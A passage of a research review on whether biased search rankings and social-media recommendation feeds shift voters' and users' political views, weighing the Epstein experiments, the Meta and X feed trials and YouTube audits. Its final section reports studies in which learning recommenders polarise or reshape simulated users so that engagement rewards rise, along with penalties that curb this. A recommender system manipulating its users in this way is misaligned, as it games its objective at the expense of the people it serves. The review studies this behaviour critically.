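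The Indian result is harder to interpret because the experiment had no neutral group. Gandhi gained 4.1 points among people whose results favoured him, Kejriwal 2.3 and Modi 4.2. A drift common to all three groups would roughly cancel in the total, as it does in the American data, but nobody can say how much each man would have gained or lost after an ordinary search. The fairest short description of the experiment is Zweig's summary that a biased ranking shifted between 2% and 4% of all the voters.

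Familiarity with the candidates may explain why the effect was about five times smaller in India. Participants there rated their familiarity at around 8 out of 10, and the experiment took place during a campaign. The American data also support this explanation, since people who said they knew the Australian candidates fairly well had a VMP of 19.3%, against 38.7% for the rest. The Indian pages may also have been less persuasive. Epstein and Robertson say they had a limited understanding of Indian politics when they chose them. After they hired a local consultant and adjusted the rankings, the VMP rose from 9.5% to 12.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

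Two larger numbers from the paper are better known than the 10.6%. One is in its summary, which says that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Zweig traces this figure to a recalculation of the Indian result that leaves out 56 people who first supported the favoured candidate and then abandoned him. This lowers the starting count from 728 to 672, and the final count of 805 is 19.8% more than 672. Epstein and Robertson justify the exclusion by arguing that a search company could learn not to show such people the biased ranking. That might be possible, but the researchers didn't predict who would react badly. They identified these people from their answers afterwards, and excluding the people a treatment failed on will make any treatment look more effective.

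The other number is 80%, the VMP among moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. Epstein and Robertson looked at many overlapping groups, and Zweig points out that doing so will produce some extreme values by chance. She also notes that the size of the group is unknown. Its reported margin of error implies that only about 20 members preferred the favoured candidate at the start, so the 80% represents a gain of about 16 people.

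### How close an election would have to be

Epstein and Robertson also estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-way race:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the proportion of voters with internet access and u is the proportion of those who are undecided. In the paper's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, so W = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%.

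In an electorate of 1,000 people, those figures give 80 undecided voters with internet access. Suppose they split evenly, 40 to 40. A VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's 40 votes to 50 and leaves the opponent with 30. Ten people have switched sides, which changes the margin by 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate. Zweig rejects the formula because Epstein and Robertson wrongly describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. But the formula still gives the correct margin for two evenly matched candidates, because each voter who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other.

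With India's VMP of 10.6%, the same calculation gives 0.85%. The paper reduces W by up to a quarter for a three-way race, which would leave at least 0.64%. Even that looks too high, because the favoured candidates in India started with about a third of the vote rather than half, so a given VMP represents fewer people. If we count people directly, 3.6% of the 80 undecided voters is about three in the electorate of 1,000. If all three switched from the main rival to the favoured candidate, the gap would change by a little under 0.6%. Some elections are decided by less, including Gillard's own race at 0.24%, but most are not.

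The formula also assumes that every undecided voter with internet access searches for the candidates and sees the biased results. In the US online experiment, 86% of participants said they had at some time looked up political candidates on a search engine, but this does not show how many would do so before a particular election. The formula further assumes that the new preference lasts until polling day and that nothing else, such as an opponent's advertising, a televised debate or an argument at home, pushes voters the other way. Epstein and Robertson measured preferences minutes after the search and concede that the effect may fade, perhaps within hours. They speculate that it would instead grow in a real campaign, because people would search many times.

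Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested part of that idea in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, using data from May 2016. The 528 participants were Americans undecided between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and some of them searched three times in a row, with results biased the same way each time. The VMP was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. If about half the participants initially leaned towards the candidate favoured by the results, those figures correspond to shifts of roughly 7, 10 and 11 percentage points. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a follow-up from the same group, describes the impact of repeated exposures as additive, but the third search added less than half as much as the second. Because the searches were done one after another, the experiment also doesn't show whether the shift would last a week.

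The first of those figures may be more informative, because these participants rated their familiarity with both candidates at about 8 out of 10, as the Indian participants did, and a single search still swayed them. Familiarity with the candidates therefore reduces the effect but does not remove it, at least among people who call themselves undecided six months before the vote.

### Warnings, alternation and other topics

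The largest repeat of the original experiment used the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested 3,600 people, most of them American, in the month before the vote. Among the third of participants who saw the search page as in the original experiment, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%.

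Another third saw a banner above the results warning them that the ranking favoured Cameron or Miliband, and the VMP fell to 22.1%. The rest saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, and the VMP fell to 13.8%. The labels seem to have worked by changing what people read, because participants who saw them spent more time on lower results, especially around the sixteenth, where the list switched from one candidate to the other.

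A warning alone therefore removed less than half of the effect, and a warning with labels removed about two-thirds. The researchers knew exactly which way the results were biased because they had created the bias themselves, whereas a browser or regulator would first have to work that out. Vaguer warnings may do very little. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others on vaccination searches, in which a general caution about misleading information hardly affected people's knowledge or attitudes unless it came with clear factual information.

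Only alternating between pages that favoured Cameron and pages that favoured Miliband prevented the effect. This is nearly true by definition, since a balanced list has no favoured candidate for people to move towards. The finding is still useful because it shows that even the best warning protected people less than a balanced list. Alternation is easy with two candidates and 15 good pages for each, but with eight candidates, or a question on which nearly all the evidence lies on one side, somebody would have to decide what balance means.

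Surprisingly, votes in the British experiment without warnings shifted more among people who showed awareness of the bias (a VMP of 67.9%) than among the others (36.8%). Epstein and Robertson had seen a similar but much weaker pattern in 2015 and suggested that people trust search engines so much that a one-sided ranking looks like proof of the candidate's merit. That explanation may be right, but the researchers couldn't assign people at random to notice the bias, and those who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as having read the results more attentively. When a banner told people about the bias, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

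Biased search rankings can also change opinions on subjects other than elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) applied the same method to three questions on which the 1,137 participants had no strong views: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Support for the favoured answer rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%, respectively. On artificial intelligence, the number who preferred the favoured answer rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people shown a biased ranking, a shift of 12.6 percentage points. That experiment did not use a mask to hide the bias, and 38.2% noticed it, so a ranking can work even when people are aware of the bias. Although the paper was published in 2024, participants in at least the first two experiments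 took part in March 2016, when far fewer people had any experience of AI.

The group reported even larger effects for video. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) tested 1,463 American voters on an imitation of YouTube whose video order and "up next" suggestion favoured one candidate. Voting preferences shifted by 51.5% to 65.6%. If these are VMPs from an even split, as in the group's other work, about 26 to 33 people in 100 moved to the favoured candidate.

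All these results come from one group using one basic method. Participants receive a biography, a choice and a search page, and have little other information. The results are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them, but any weakness in the method would affect them all.

### What happens when the first page is balanced

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested the effect differently in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They pointed out that Epstein and Robertson's rankings put the favoured candidate's pages first and also filled nearly all of the opening screen with them. People might therefore shift because of an order effect, in which they give more weight to an item because of its position, even when they have seen the whole list, or because of an exposure effect, in which they move towards the majority view among the items they read.

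To separate the two, Draws and colleagues gave 364 participants a single page of ten search results, always with five on each side of a topic. They used topics on which most people have only mild opinions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. The most biased version put all five results for one side first, while the least biased mixed the two sides. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the results, and rated their attitude on a seven-point scale before and after.

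Seventy percent of the participants changed their attitude by at least a point, but the size of the change was much the same whichever order of search results they saw. The data were 8.56 times as probable if the order made no difference as if it did (a ratio called the Bayes factor). By the usual convention, that is moderate evidence of no effect.

The main analysis used the size of each person's change in opinion but ignored its direction, a weakness that is not apparent from the headline result. After a pro-zoo ranking, someone who moved a point towards keeping zoos would score 1, and so would someone who moved a point the other way. The analysis could therefore test whether a biased order makes people change their minds more, but not whether it pulls them towards the favoured side. Draws and colleagues had planned to use direction too, but dropped it because the effects of rankings favouring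 opposite sides would have cancelled each other out. They could have avoided this by counting every move towards the favoured side as positive.

Their further analyses come closer to doing that. Among people who saw the most biased order, attitudes moved by an average of +0.50 points when the supporting pages came first and −0.17 when the opposing pages did. That difference is about half a standard deviation and would arise by chance roughly one time in a hundred. In the least biased version, the averages were almost the same, at +0.13 and +0.11. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance and made several others, so the result deserves caution. But a modest SEME would produce this pattern, and the pattern comes from the experiment that people most often cite as evidence against SEME.

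The click data suggest that the ranking changed opinions by influencing which pages people read, rather than through the order itself. When all the supporting pages came first, they made up 74% of the pages people opened, compared with 32% when the opposing pages came first. People who opened a larger share of supporting pages also tended to become more supportive. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, which side came first made no detectable difference, though with so few people a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

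That account would reconcile the two sets of experiments. Suppose a reader works down the list from the top and sides with whatever most of the pages say. On Kadoodle with the stronger mask, the first ten results support the favoured candidate nine to one, and she would have to read nearly all 30 to see an even mixture. She is therefore likely to side with that candidate whether she reads a few pages or many. On the most biased list that Draws and colleagues used, she would see an even mixture after ten results, so she would get a one-sided picture if she stopped after three pages but not if she read thoroughly. The account also explains why the labels in the British experiment, which sent people further down the page, reduced the effect.

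Draws and colleagues made thorough reading more likely than usual. Because of the two-minute minimum and the ten-result list, people opened the first result about 55% of the time and those from the sixth down about 15% of the time. In ordinary searches, the tenth result gets only about 3%. Their finding therefore provides little evidence about people who glance at two results on a phone. More than half of the participants also happened to answer the question about obesity, so the study barely tested the other topics.

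Another independent experiment also suggests that reading matters. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) introduced a measure of how far the order of a list favours one side and tested whether it predicted changes of opinion. Participants gave their view on a question, saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, and gave their view again. The measure predicted the shift only in trials where the participant clicked on at least one result. Participants chose whether to click, so those trials may not be typical. But if seeing the headlines in a biased order were enough to change opinions, the order should also have affected participants who opened nothing.

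Draws and colleagues list further studies that found that opinions shifted after people saw one-sided rankings, including a 2014 experiment on vaccination by Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto. Independent work supports the direction of the effect under suitable conditions, but the very large effects come almost entirely from Epstein's group.

### What real search engines show and what people choose

Even a strong effect matters only if real rankings are slanted. Robertson, who co-authored the original experiments, later helped collect unusually good evidence on what people see. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues persuaded several hundred Americans to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 election seasons. The extension saved more than 330,000 pages of Google results that appeared on their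 screens, and other records showed which results they followed and what else they read online.

The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did). They then compared what strong Republicans and strong Democrats saw and read.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
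| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news. The 2020 gap was comparable to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and differences in what people typed explained at least part of it. The gaps were larger when people chose for themselves. In 2020, the gap in overall reading was about as wide as the distance between Fox News and the more right-wing site Breitbart. Unreliable news sites were rare in the results, appearing on about 2% of result pages in 2018 and fewer than 1% in 2020.

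These findings count against the fear that Google shows each party's supporters results slanted toward their own side, but they don't rule out a slant in the results everyone sees. If Google had placed the same pro-Clinton or pro-Trump pages at the top for all users, the gap between the parties would have been zero. Scores for whole sites also can't show whether a particular article favors a candidate. Robertson and colleagues warn that a score of zero doesn't mean neutral, so the slightly left-of-zero score of mainstream national outlets isn't evidence of left-wing bias.

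The results suggest that people without strong views are the most vulnerable to a slanted ranking. Strong Republicans followed more right-leaning sources than independents did, even after the researchers allowed for their search terms, so some committed voters pick out familiar names wherever they appear in the results. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, where people had mild views, prior attitude made no detectable difference to which side's pages they opened, and they mostly clicked near the top. This makes Epstein and Robertson's focus on undecided voters sensible, but it also means their percentages should not be applied to an entire electorate.

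Audits of search rankings have found mixed evidence of bias. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) compared the political leaning and credibility of results at each of the first ten positions on several search engines. It found no consistent bias by rank for queries about LGBTIQ+ topics, whether they were phrased neutrally or negatively. For queries about individual people, it found some patterns in political leaning, but the overall influence of rank was inconsistent. The paper also notes that earlier research had found rankings that consistently favoured one political orientation. Whether search results are slanted may depend on the engine, subject and period.

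Rankings could also become biased without anyone intending it. Clicks can keep an early leader at the top of a ranking. A candidate's high rank could also win supporters, whose interest would then raise the rank. Epstein and Robertson call this a digital bandwagon effect and offer a mathematical model of it, which they describe as highly conjectural.

### The dispute over real elections

Epstein's claims about actual elections have gone far beyond these experiments, and they have changed over time. *Search Engine Agendas*, an early report on the research in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, says he admitted there was no evidence that any search company had ever tried to manipulate election rankings. He worried that a company or a rogue employee could easily do it, and proposed an equal-time rule like the one for American broadcasters. Google called the idea a conspiracy theory.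 Its head of search, Amit Singhal, said the company had never re-ranked results on any topic to manipulate users' sentiment.

In 2018, Epstein wrote on the blog ProMarket that Google had "likely been determining the outcomes" of upwards of a quarter of the world's national elections. That figure may come from the 2015 paper's remark that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. If so, the claim goes well beyond the remark. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, overturning a 3% margin requires a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 37.5%. Epstein and Robertson measured almost exactly that among Americans choosing between two unfamiliar Australian candidates, but their figure for Indian voters was far lower. Google would also have needed a slanted ranking in every one of those elections, and the slant would have had to favor the candidate who would otherwise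 have lost.

His article does cite some evidence of slant. In the months before the 2016 election, his team preserved 13,207 election-related searches and found that the results, especially Google's, favoured Clinton in all ten positions on the first page. He also cites the European Commission's 2017 fine of $2.7 billion against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. That case shows that a search company may bend a ranking for commercial gain, which is a reason not to rely on its assurances, but it is not evidence that the company favours particular candidates.

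The best-known estimate is that Google shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016. Trump repeated it in 2019 with an exaggerated upper limit, and the fact-checker John Kruzel examined the paper behind it in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (2019). He reported that the data came from 95 people, only 21 of them undecided, over 25 days. The research team hired raters online to judge whether the search results were biased. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computational journalism specialist at Northwestern University, said the paper contained too little information to tell how its model turned those judgements into millions of votes. Epstein did not reply when Kruzel asked him for the formula.

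Epstein told Kruzel that he had never accused Google of deliberately manipulating the election, which is hard to reconcile with his later testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. That testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), says that Google had shifted the 2.6 million votes "using subliminal techniques" and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. Epstein and colleagues' 2025 paper does not address whether real results are biased. It responds to critics that experiments with a single search may underestimate the effect, since people normally search repeatedly. Outside the experiments, however, people also encounter news, advertisements and conversations.

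The 2016 study's central finding is especially hard to trust because the researchers discarded Gmail users' results for looking less biased. They suggested that Google might have recognised these people and sent them neutral rankings. By that reasoning, even unbiased results count as evidence of manipulation, because Google could be concealing it. The results they kept show a slant only when compared with equal treatment of the two candidates. If most of the pages published about the election that autumn were more favourable to Clinton than to Trump, a ranking that took no account of politics would have looked much the same.

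## Do recommendation feeds change what people believe?

The recommender behind a social media feed predicts what someone wants from their past behaviour, whereas a search engine starts from a question. Researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people for between ten days and six months, then asked about their politics. Some experiments found no effect on attitudes and others found small ones. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each experiment changed, and especially from whether people already had an algorithmic feed when it began.

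### From predicted clicks to a sorted list

When someone opens a feed, the platform gathers candidate posts from accounts she follows and often from others. A statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely she is to click on each post, like it, reply to it and so on. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

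score = (click weight × P(click)) + (like weight × P(like)) + (reply weight × P(reply))

Real rankers have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The code that Twitter published that spring weighted a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5, so a 1% chance of a reply added more to a tweet's score than a 25% chance of a like.

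Suppose a resident's feed has three posts about the bus plan: the transport authority's map of the new route, a nurse's account of getting home after a night shift, and an insult aimed at everyone who opposes the plan. A click has a weight of 1 and a like has a weight of 2.

| Post | P(click) | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Score if a reply has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
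| Map | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Nurse's account | 20% | 12% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Insult | 10% | 4% | 8% | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Raising the weight on replies from 1 to 10 reverses the order of the posts. The nurse's account comes first only if that weight is between 3 and 5.2. The posts and the predictions stay the same, and nothing in the formula refers to buses or politics. An engineer who raised the weight because replies bring people back to the site would promote the insult without having seen it.

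### What people click on and what they say they want

A ranker like this treats a click as a sign that the user wanted the post. Milli and colleagues tested that assumption in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order.

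The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm had apparently learned to select tweets that people react to, including political tweets that they often didn't want to see.

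Ranking by what users say they want can also reduce their exposure to the other side. When the researchers re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by her stated preferences, the top ten became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A real platform has more tweets to choose from, which might include civil ones from opponents that she would welcome, so the trade-off may be less severe there.

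People also said that the political tweets the algorithm chose made them feel worse about the other side. But they answered right after reading each tweet, and the feeling may fade within a month. Measuring lasting changes requires an experiment that alters people's feeds for some time.

### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. For three months, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

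People given the new feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer's (2023) summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues report a related experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

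Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes Guess and colleagues' conclusion that their findings "rule out even modest effects". Whether that is right depends on what counts as modest. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect on affective polarization in three of the Meta experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1 over 40 years. That rise averages a little under 0.03 a year. An effect just below 0.03 would therefore match about a year of the national trend after only six weeks with a different feed.

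Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper by Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Facebook's usual algorithm may therefore have shown people more news from untrustworthy sources than the one in the study did.

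Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues answer that this caveat doesn't cover a comparison feed that changed partway through the experiment. But the emergency measures probably don't explain all of the difference in untrustworthy content. The algorithmic feed contained 41% less of it than the chronological feed. Even if the measures cut it by 24% for the entire three months, the usual algorithm would still have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. This is a rough check, because the two groups defined "untrustworthy" differently. The result on attitudes is harder to judge, because the emergency changes may have removed the posts most likely to inflame people. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of the algorithmic one.

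### Switching it on and off on X

X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

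| Outcome | Already chronological: stayed | Already chronological: switched to algorithm | Already algorithmic: stayed | Already algorithmic: switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

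Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, roughly enough to move someone from the median to the 55th percentile. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero even though that test had three times as many people. Party allegiance and affective polarization did not change in either test. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change within weeks, whereas many people hold less firm opinions about a foreign president or a new court case.

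The researchers also found that conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. This is a mild slant to the right relative to the accounts users followed, although liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. The feeds differed more in their share of posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes moved opinions. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure of that.

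### Why the two tests can disagree

People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, going back to that setting would not have brought back the old feed. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the experiment. Among people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, posts by conservative accounts took up 9 percentage points more of that feed, a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%.

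Suppose someone has used an algorithmic feed for years and 26% of the posts in it are conservative. A chronological feed of the accounts she has followed in that time would be 24% conservative, so switching the algorithm off lowers the share by two points. For a person whose chronological feed starts at 15%, switching the algorithm on would eventually raise the share by eleven points. The second change is larger because it includes the gradual change in which accounts the person follows, while switching the algorithm off removes only what it adds at the moment.

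By 2020, most Facebook users had used algorithmically ranked feeds for years. The lack of an effect in the Meta experiment could therefore mean either that feeds don't influence attitudes or that they had already done so long before the experiment began. On X, 76% of participants were already using the default algorithmic feed, so for most of them any such shift would have happened before the study measured their attitudes.

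The followed accounts are only part of an explanation. Nobody in the X experiment switched to the algorithmic feed and then back, so it is an inference that the new opinions persist. The two groups also differed from the start, as the chronological users were older and more educated, and had deliberately changed a setting. Adjusting for the recorded differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but an unrecorded trait, such as a liking for control, might account for it. Only about four more people in every hundred followed a conservative account, fewer than the number whose view of Zelensky changed, so new follows may be a better explanation of why a shift would last than of how it began.

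Both experiments also changed participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead analyses a debate as a whole and finds that a chronological feed consistently makes it less segregated. An experiment that surveys separate individuals could miss that kind of change.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

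The Meta and X experiments tested rankings that the platforms already offered. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the ranking themselves to find out how much a feed could change people if somebody designed it to. *Science* published the work in 2025.

Researchers recruited 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 election and gave them a browser extension that re-sorted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as partisan animosity or support for political violence, and classified a post as hostile if it contained at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week and inserted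 extra ones into another group's.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party's supporters on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but chance would be unlikely to produce two such opposite results. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to the average rise in American polarization over about three years. While scrolling, the first group also felt less anger and sadness and the second group felt more, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

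X's own algorithm had no effect on affective polarization in 2023, but a week of re-sorting the feed did. A plausible reason is that the re-sorting targeted posts expressing contempt for the other party, while the choice between the two standard feeds changed many things at once. The re-sorting only required a model to classify posts, which a modestly capable system can easily do.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Four aimed to reduce polarization, for example by promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets to improve people's knowledge of the news. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards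 the two parties by 1.5 points. They had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents or knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

That 1.5-point effect is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual threshold have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Fewer than half the participants answered the last survey. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and the result is close to the one from X a few months earlier. The same rankings might also have a larger effect if a platform adopted them, because the researchers could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

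| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right on current issues |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1,256 | 10 days, 7 of them with a changed feed | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder |
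| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five new rankings, four of them meant to reduce polarization | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties narrower by 1.5 points |

The effects don't grow with the length of the experiment. Six months of the new rankings had no larger effect than one week of hiding hostile posts, so a weekly effect can't be multiplied by 52 to estimate a yearly one.

### YouTube

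Some of the strongest evidence against large effects comes from research on YouTube, which critics have accused of drawing viewers into ever more extreme videos. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched an opening video and then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The fourth experiment assigned people sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

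Liu and colleagues found that slanted video recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Their method could detect some effects, since the choice of opening video did affect people with moderate views. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible minority.

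Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared YouTube's recommendations with what people chose for themselves. They used 125 real viewing histories, most of which included far-right videos. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the others followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first suggestion in the sidebar. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate news, and far-right suggestions almost vanished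 from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed longer on the homepage.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit with 100,000 automated accounts. YouTube recommended videos matching a user's politics, and the share from extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels grew as an account followed more recommendations. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because recommendations may lean towards a viewer's side and still lean less than the videos she would pick unaided.

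Comparing recommendations with a person's own choices has the same weakness as switching an algorithm off. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the real viewer's choices as her preferences, but some of those preferences may have come from earlier recommendations. A recommender that helped to radicalise her years ago could look moderate compared with what she now chooses. The viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they can't settle whether the earlier complaints were justified.

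### Could a ranker learn to make its users easier to please?

In the experiments so far, any change in people's views could be a side effect of showing them engaging posts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more worrying possibility in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by changing users than by finding out what they like, because some people's clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are among the most predictable, so the algorithm would learn to push users towards such views.

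Suppose a user with mild views clicks on 40% of the moderate posts in her feed and 30% of the partisan ones. After seeing 20 partisan posts, she develops a taste for them and clicks on 60%. Showing her 20 moderate posts gets 8 clicks, while 20 partisan posts get 6. Showing her 100 moderate posts gets 40 clicks, while 100 partisan posts get 54 (20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.6). Partisan posts pull ahead after the thirtieth. A system that learns by trial and error could learn to show her partisan posts without any concept of a belief, provided that its training rewards it for clicks that come much later.

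The ranker described at the start of this section gets no such credit. It learns to predict the next click, so it would keep showing her moderate posts. But selecting among learners can bring the incentive back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simple game in which one move gave a larger immediate reward and the other raised the reward in the next round. A learner optimizing only for the current round should always have taken the immediate reward. When the researchers ran many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best, some learned to choose the move that helped the next round, because learners that did so had better records. In a simulated recommender, strong versions of this selection process raised performance by changing the users. Regularly moving the learners between environments,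 so that none benefited from the changes it had caused, removed the problem in the simple game.

Companies select rankers in a loosely similar way. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test versions of an algorithm on different groups of users to find the one that best keeps people coming back. If one version happened to make its users more loyal by making them more habitual or partisan, it could win the test without anyone knowing why. But these tests compare far fewer versions than the simulation did, and engineers look at the results.

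Other recommenders do learn from later rewards. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender of political posts that used Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring the most reward over time. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement shifted simulated users' preferences. They then used records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalised it for moving those preferences too far from what they would have been without its influence. The penalised version avoided the manipulative behaviour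 and still kept users engaged.

In all three studies, the researchers designed the simulated users to be changed by recommendations. The results show that ordinary learning methods will exploit this susceptibility when it exists, but they can't show how susceptible real people are. The small effects in the field experiments suggest that real people are often only slightly susceptible.

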